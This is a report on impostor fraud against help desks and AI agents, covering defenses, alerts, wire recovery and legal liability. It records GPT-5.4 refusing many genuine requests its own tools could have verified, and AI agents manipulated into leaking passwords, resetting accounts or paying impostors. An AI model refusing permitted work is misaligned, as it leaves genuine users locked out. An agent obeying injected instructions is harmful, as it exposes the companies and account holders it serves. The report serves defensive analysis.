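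But an average success rate is a poor guide to what a criminal who keeps trying and adapts can achieve. OpenAI reports that most of the attacks it knows of fail because training makes the agent refuse. It can't count attacks that nobody noticed, and it doesn't rely on refusal alone. Its engineers also look for two things that an attacker needs. A "source" is a way to influence the agent, such as an email it will read. A "sink" is an ability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context, such as sending data to an outsider. Blocking the sink therefore protects the company even if the email has convinced the agent.

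OpenAI built Safe Url, a check for ChatGPT designed to detect when the assistant is about to send a third party something it learned in the conversation. It then either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transfer and tells the agent to find another way. Blocking is the stronger option because people readily approve prompts. A similar check on outgoing email could have stopped the agent at Varonis from sending passwords to "Dan". It would not stop a reset or a payment to a new account, which need their own checks.

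The evidence favors limits enforced outside the model wherever software can check a definite fact, such as whether a code went to the registered phone or a supplier has confirmed an account number. It then hardly matters how plausible the model finds the requester's story. Suspicion is most useful for requests that fall within every limit. A regular supplier may bill for work it never did, using the right name and the usual account, for an amount under the cap. Or a colleague may ask for figures that he is entitled to see but has never needed. The software checks would stop neither request, but an agent that notices something odd and asks about it could prevent a loss.

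Outside checks also reduce the harm that suspicion does to genuine users. GPT-5.4's own tools would have confirmed many of the genuine requests it refused. Training a model to doubt more, without making it use the available check, would probably increase such refusals. If the agent instead has to start the check for every reset, its suspicion delays the real Elena Marsh only by the time it takes to enter a code. Without a check, the agent has to guess, and a more suspicious model will more often leave her locked out.

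## Alerts, recovery and who bears the loss

If a company finds out soon enough that a clerk or an agent has believed an impostor, it can still limit the damage, because the impostor needs time to move money to another account or to get from an ordinary login to something worth stealing. The company itself, its bank, a contractor or an insurer bears the loss of whatever the company can't recover.

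### Notices to people the impostor doesn't control

Clorox required confirmation emails to both the employee and the employee's manager after each reset. The employee's email was meant for a Clorox address, according to Security Boulevard, and an impostor who has just taken over the account may be able to open that mailbox and delete the warning. The manager's email offers more protection because it goes to a different mailbox. Similarly, a notice about a changed phone number or email address should go to the old one, since the impostor may control the new one.

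Software should send these notices. A worker who skips the identity check will probably skip the email too, as Clorox alleges happened, and an agent fooled by the caller has no reason to warn anyone. But a notice helps only if the recipient reads it, realizes that someone else requested the change and has a quick way to stop it.

Meta's letter to Nebraska's attorney general does not mention any notice to the address already on an Instagram account when someone reset its password through the support assistant. The Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) gives 19 June as the date Meta notified the people affected, nine weeks after the first known takeovers. Instagram had reportedly started sending them password-reset notifications in early June, according to a report quoted in Pixel Envy's *Meta Says A.I.-assisted Account Hijackings Began in April*. Unexpected password-reset messages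 are also a common form of phishing, so some recipients may have ignored the notifications.

### Risk scores that nobody read

Logs can reveal a fraud that no notice has exposed. In May 2009, criminals took money from the online bank account of Patco, a small building company in Maine. The federal appeals court ruling in *Patco Constr. Co., Inc. v. People's United Bank* (Lynch, 2012) describes what the bank's software recorded.

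Patco used online banking mainly to pay its staff. It did so on Fridays, from its own offices, and never paid more than $36,634.74 at a time. On Thursday 7 May, someone with an employee's password and the answers to her security questions ordered payments of $56,594 to people Patco had never paid, from a device and an internet address that were new to the bank. The bank's software scored the risk of every transaction from 0 to 1,000. Patco's transactions usually scored from 10 to 214, and this one scored 790.

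Nobody at the bank read the score or phoned Patco, and the bank paid the money out the next day. The criminals ordered $115,620 that Friday and continued the following week. Over seven days they made six withdrawals totaling $588,851, of which the bank blocked or recovered $243,407. A phone call on the first day might have prevented the entire loss. The bank started reviewing high-risk transactions by hand later that year, and now calls customers about unusual ones.

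The bank says it also offered email alerts, but Patco denies having heard of them. A customer had to open two tabs on the website and then follow several more steps to turn them on.

### Undoing a reset

To reverse a fraudulent reset, the help desk removes the impostor's phone from the account, sets a new password and ends every open session, since an impostor who is already signed in may not need the password again. It also has to look for anything he changed, such as other people's logins or bank details. Meta did something like this for all the accounts at once and promised to review similar recovery tools on its other platforms.

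This works well if the impostor has had only a few minutes. After two days inside Marks and Spencer's network, the intruders had done damage that no help desk could reverse. Archie Norman, the chairman, told the Business and Trade Sub-Committee that any successful attack leads to weeks of rebuilding. The company reconstructed how the intruders got in and where they went, and gave the details to the National Crime Agency. At first it allowed no remote work on its systems, so staff had to go to a protected data center. It lost roughly £10 million in profit each week its online shop was closed.

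### How the FBI's recovery team freezes a transfer

A bank transfer is harder to reverse because the money leaves the company's control. The FBI set up its Recovery Asset Team in 2018 to reach the receiving bank before the criminal empties the account. FBI's *Domestic Financial Fraud Kill Chain (D-FFKC) Process* and the bureau's 2025 annual report describe the steps:

1. The victim asks the sending bank to recall the payment and to provide a letter of indemnity, which protects the receiving bank if returning the money turns out to be a mistake.
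2. The victim files a complaint with IC3 that includes the full transaction details.
3. If the case meets the team's criteria, the team sends those details to a known contact at the receiving bank and asks for a freeze.
4. If the money has already moved on, the team asks the next bank to freeze it. For transfers abroad, it works with the US Treasury's financial crime unit and the FBI's overseas offices.

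| Transfers in 2025 | Incidents | Attempted theft | Frozen | Share frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within the United States | 3,574 | $833 million | $507 million | 61% |
| Abroad | 326 | $331 million | $172 million | 52% |
| All | 3,900 | $1,164 million | $679 million | 58% |

(The attempted theft abroad is the total minus the domestic figure.)

The 58% is a share of dollars, so a few large freezes can raise it a lot. It also covers only cases in which the team tried to freeze the money. IC3 received 24,768 BEC complaints in 2025, more than six times the number of incidents the team handled, and the team's incidents also included tech-support scams and hijacked bank accounts. A typical BEC victim should therefore not expect a 58% chance of getting the money back. Freezing money is also only the first step toward returning it, and FACC waited about nine years for its money.

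The FBI tells victims that "time is of the essence". Its totals don't show how quickly the chance of a freeze falls, but the first hours matter because each onward transfer adds another bank that has to agree to freeze the money. But speed alone may not be enough. In August 2025, some home buyers sent more than $449,000 to an impostor posing as their attorneys. They told their bank, and the real attorneys tried several times to reach the receiving bank but couldn't. When the FBI's team asked for a freeze, the receiving bank replied that the full amount was still there and on hold.

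A company can prepare for this by finding out what its bank will do about a recall and whom to call at night. An AI agent could help by assembling the transaction details within minutes. But an agent can also make recovery harder if an impostor persuades it to pay many accounts. The FBI reports that criminals use some hijacked bank accounts to send 50 or more simultaneous transfers to different recipients at several banks, and someone has to try to recover each one.

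### Three hours, two days and six weeks

| Victim | Fraud began | Victim discovered it | Time to discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clorox | 11 August 2023 | The same day, by its own account | About 3 hours |
| Marks and Spencer | 17 April 2025 | Late afternoon, 19 April 2025 | 2 days |
| Meta | 17 April 2026 | 31 May 2026 | 44 days |

The three-hour figure for Clorox is uncertain. It comes from the company's lawsuit, reported by The Record, but Infosecurity Magazine's *Clorox Sues IT Service Provider Cognizant for Causing 2023 Cyber-Attack* says Clorox detected suspicious activity on 14 August, three days after the calls. The three hours may have been counted from a later point in the attack.

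Meta's upper bound works out to about 460 accounts a day. At that steady rate, about 920 people would have been affected if Meta had noticed after two days, and under 60 if it had noticed after three hours. The real rate probably rose as more people learned the method, in which case early discovery would have spared an even larger share of them.

The attackers at Clorox and Marks and Spencer moved through company networks, where security staff look for intruders. At Meta, each takeover was a small, separate event that looked like a user recovering an account, which was what Meta had built the tool for. A human help desk would need many workers to make the same mistake 460 times a day, and some of them might have told each other about the odd requests. Meta's tool could repeat the mistake without any employee handling a request.

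Meta could have caught this by counting the reset links sent to addresses that weren't on the account. According to Meta, the tool should never have sent any, so a separate program could have counted them every hour and switched the tool off at the first one. That program would have had to compare the addresses itself, because the code that normally did so was broken.

The three questions give different results for these defenses:

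| Defense | What fact does it check? | Who or what enforces it? | Must someone notice something wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice to the old contact details and the manager | The real account holder asked for the change | Software can send it | Yes, the recipient |
| Review of logs or risk scores | The activity fits the account's usual pattern | Whoever has the job of reading them | Yes |
| A count that switches the tool off | No reset has gone to an address that isn't on file | Software | No |
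| Recall of a wire | None, because it starts with a report of fraud | The banks, sometimes at the FBI's request | Yes, the victim |

Notices and logs work for AI agents much as they do for help desks, because they record what happened to the account rather than the agent's judgment of the caller. They still help only if somebody reads them. A company could have a second agent read the logs, provided it gets the raw records, not the first agent's summary.

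### Who pays for a fraudulent business wire

In the United States, the loss from a fraudulent business transfer falls on either the customer or the bank under Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code (UCC), a model law that the states enact as their own. Minnesota Legislature's *Authorized and Verified Payment Orders* contains the main rule, and Nevada Legislature's *Unenforceability of certain verified payment orders* an important exception. A court works through them roughly as follows:

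1. **Did the customer authorize the payment?** If so, the payment is the customer's own. It is also the customer's own if the law of agency, under which an employee's acts can bind an employer, makes the customer responsible for it.
2. **If not, did the bank follow a reasonable security procedure?** The customer still bears the loss if the two had agreed on a procedure for verifying payments, the procedure was "commercially reasonable", and the bank proves that it acted in good faith and followed both the procedure and the customer's written instructions.
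3. **Did the breach come from the customer's side?** The bank bears the loss after all if the customer proves that it did not. The customer has to show that the order was not the work of anyone it had trusted with payments, or of anyone who got into its systems or obtained the necessary information from a source it controlled. It doesn't matter whether the customer was careless.

Most business email compromise is probably decided at the first step. At Medidata, the employees who entered and approved the $4.77 million transfer had the power to do so and meant to send it. In such cases, the bank's procedure for detecting outsiders is irrelevant. The second step matters when a criminal gets hold of a login and orders the payment himself.

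A judge decides whether a procedure was commercially reasonable by considering what the customer wanted, the size, type and frequency of its usual payments, what alternatives the bank offered, and what similar banks and customers use. If a customer turns down a reasonable procedure, chooses another and agrees in writing to be bound by payments made under it, the court must treat the chosen procedure as reasonable, which favors the bank.

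### Patco and Choice Escrow

Patco sued the bank over the $345,444 that remained missing. The trial court ruled for the bank, but the US Court of Appeals for the First Circuit reversed that decision in 2012. The appeals court found the bank's security unreasonable even though the bank's login technology fully complied with federal regulators' guidance (Day Pitney, *Court Rules Bank's Security Procedures Were Not Commercially Reasonable*, 2012).

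The main problem was how the bank had set up its security questions. The software was designed to present them when a payment looked risky or exceeded an amount set by the bank. In 2008 the bank lowered that amount from $100,000 to $1, so Patco had to answer the questions for every payment. As a result, a payment with a risk score of 790 received the same treatment as one with a score of 10, and any malicious software on Patco's computers had far more chances to record the answers. Inside Privacy's *First Circuit Finds Bank's Online Security Procedures Commercially Unreasonable* notes that the bank also had not adopted other common measures, such as using devices that generate one-time codes or confirming payments through a second channel.

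The court sent the case back to the trial court without ordering the bank to pay. It left open what duties Article 4A placed on Patco.

Two years later, another federal appeals court ruled for the bank. Choice Escrow and Land Title, a company that held money for property buyers and sellers, had lost $440,000 in a single internet wire transfer, according to Orrick's *Eighth Circuit Holds Bank That Complied With Reasonable Security Procedures Not Responsible* (2014). Its bank, BancorpSouth, had offered passwords, device recognition, limits on amounts, and dual control. Choice declined dual control, according to Quimbee's *Choice Escrow and Land Title, LLC v. BancorpSouth Bank*. In *Choice Escrow and Land Title v. BancorpSouth Bank* (2014), the Eighth Circuit found the bank's procedures reasonable, so the loss fell on Choice.

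ECLR's *Choice Escrow and Land Title, LLC v. BancorpSouth Bank* (2014) contrasts that decision with *Patco*, which observers generally thought had increased the burden on banks. The two decisions are still fairly consistent, because each court ruled against the party that had failed to use better protection. Patco's bank had it available but didn't use it, and Choice refused it when its bank offered it.

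### Clorox's suit against Cognizant

Article 4A doesn't apply to Clorox's losses because Clorox sent no wire. Who bears them depends on its contract with Cognizant and the general law of negligence. TechRadar's *Clorox sues Cognizant for "giving away" passwords which led to major breach* lists four claims: breach of contract, breach of the duty of good faith and fair dealing, gross negligence and intentional misrepresentation. Cybersecurity Dive reports that Clorox also accuses Cognizant of handling the aftermath badly and prolonging the recovery.

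Clorox wants punitive damages on top of the $380 million, and it has asked for a jury trial. Cognizant argues that its job was a narrow one and, in a statement published in CRN's *Clorox Sues Cognizant For Allegedly Providing Network Credentials Without Authentication*, blames Clorox's "inept internal cybersecurity system". This defense may have some merit, since a well-protected network should not collapse because of a few wrongly reset passwords, but it doesn't explain why the workers asked the caller no questions.

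*Cognizant Must Face Clorox's $380M Suit Over Login Sharing* (Atkins, 2026) reports that in March 2026 a California judge dismissed the claim of intentional misrepresentation but let most of the case go ahead. Most importantly, the judge declined to strike out the $380 million claim, according to Hunton's *Can You Bypass a Liability Cap?*, a law firm's commentary. The companies' 2013 contract capped damages and excluded indirect losses, with exceptions for gross negligence and for duties involving data. The judge also treated resetting passwords and MFA as a critical security function rather than low-level administrative work, which could support a finding of gross negligence.

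At this stage a judge asks whether the allegations, if true, would be enough to support the claim, so the ruling doesn't establish that Cognizant was grossly negligent. Clorox could still lose, or the companies could settle. Clorox has already recovered $100 million of its loss from its insurers. Marks and Spencer also expected a substantial insurance payment. It had doubled its cover the year before the attack, choosing to bear small losses itself and insure against a catastrophe.

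### When an agent carries out the procedure

These rules assume that people give the orders and follow the procedures. No court has yet decided how they apply when an impostor deceives an AI agent, but Article 4A's wording and the two bank cases suggest some answers.

Suppose Brightwell Tiles' customer lets an agent send payments, and an impostor persuades it to send the dollar equivalent of £48,000 from an American account. The customer gave the agent that power, so a court would probably treat the payment as authorized, just as it would if the impostor had fooled a clerk. The customer would then bear the loss.

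The outcome is less clear if the agent exceeds its authority, for example by paying more than the company's internal limit. The company could argue that it never authorized the payment. The bank would reply that it had followed the agreed procedure, since the agent used a valid login. The company would then have to rely on the exception for breaches that did not come from its side. That looks difficult, because an impostor who controls the company's payment agent by email has arguably gained access to the company's own systems. A limit that exists only in the agent's prompt doesn't bind the bank. Giving the bank the limit in writing would be much safer, because the bank has to show that it complied with such instructions.

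A company that accepts dual control removes its protection if it then gives one agent both logins, just as FACC's team leader held both bank cards. The bank still sees two users approve the payment, so it has followed a reasonable procedure. Under *Choice Escrow*, the customer is unlikely to recover the loss from the bank.

Banks face a similar uncertainty if they use agents to run their side of the procedure. If a bank promised a callback and its agent never made one, the bank has not complied. If the agent called the right number but accepted an evasive answer, a court would have to decide whether that counts as following the procedure. *Patco* suggests that a bank can't rely on having bought approved technology if its records showed a problem and nobody acted. Judges also compare a bank's procedure with those in general use, and there is little established practice for payments made by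 agents. If a customer's agent pays at any hour, the customer's usual pattern may also be harder to recognize, and Patco's fraudulent payments stood out because they departed from its usual pattern.

An outsourced help desk's liability would depend on whether using the agent amounted to gross negligence. Software can't be negligent in law, so a court would presumably look at the people who chose it, tested it and decided what it could do. A provider would have a weak defense if it gave an agent an unrestricted reset tool after tests had shown that impostors could deceive the agent. Its defense would be much stronger if the software demanded proof before every reset, even if an impostor had obtained that proof. If other courts follow the California ruling, it will be harder for a provider to argue that resets are too routine to matter.

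Companies can partly settle who bears a loss in advance by contract. They have considerable freedom to do this with a help-desk provider, but less with a bank. *Technology and Outsourcing 2025* (Harvey, Parks and colleagues, 2025) describes caps on damages with negotiated exceptions, though many states don't let a provider disclaim liability for gross negligence. Under Patco's agreement with its bank, use of the password authenticated every transaction and the bank was liable only for gross negligence, but Article 4A mostly doesn't let the parties change its rules by agreement. The Minnesota Legislature's *Unenforceability of Certain Verified Payment Orders* does let a bank agree in writing to limit its right to charge the customer for unauthorized payments.
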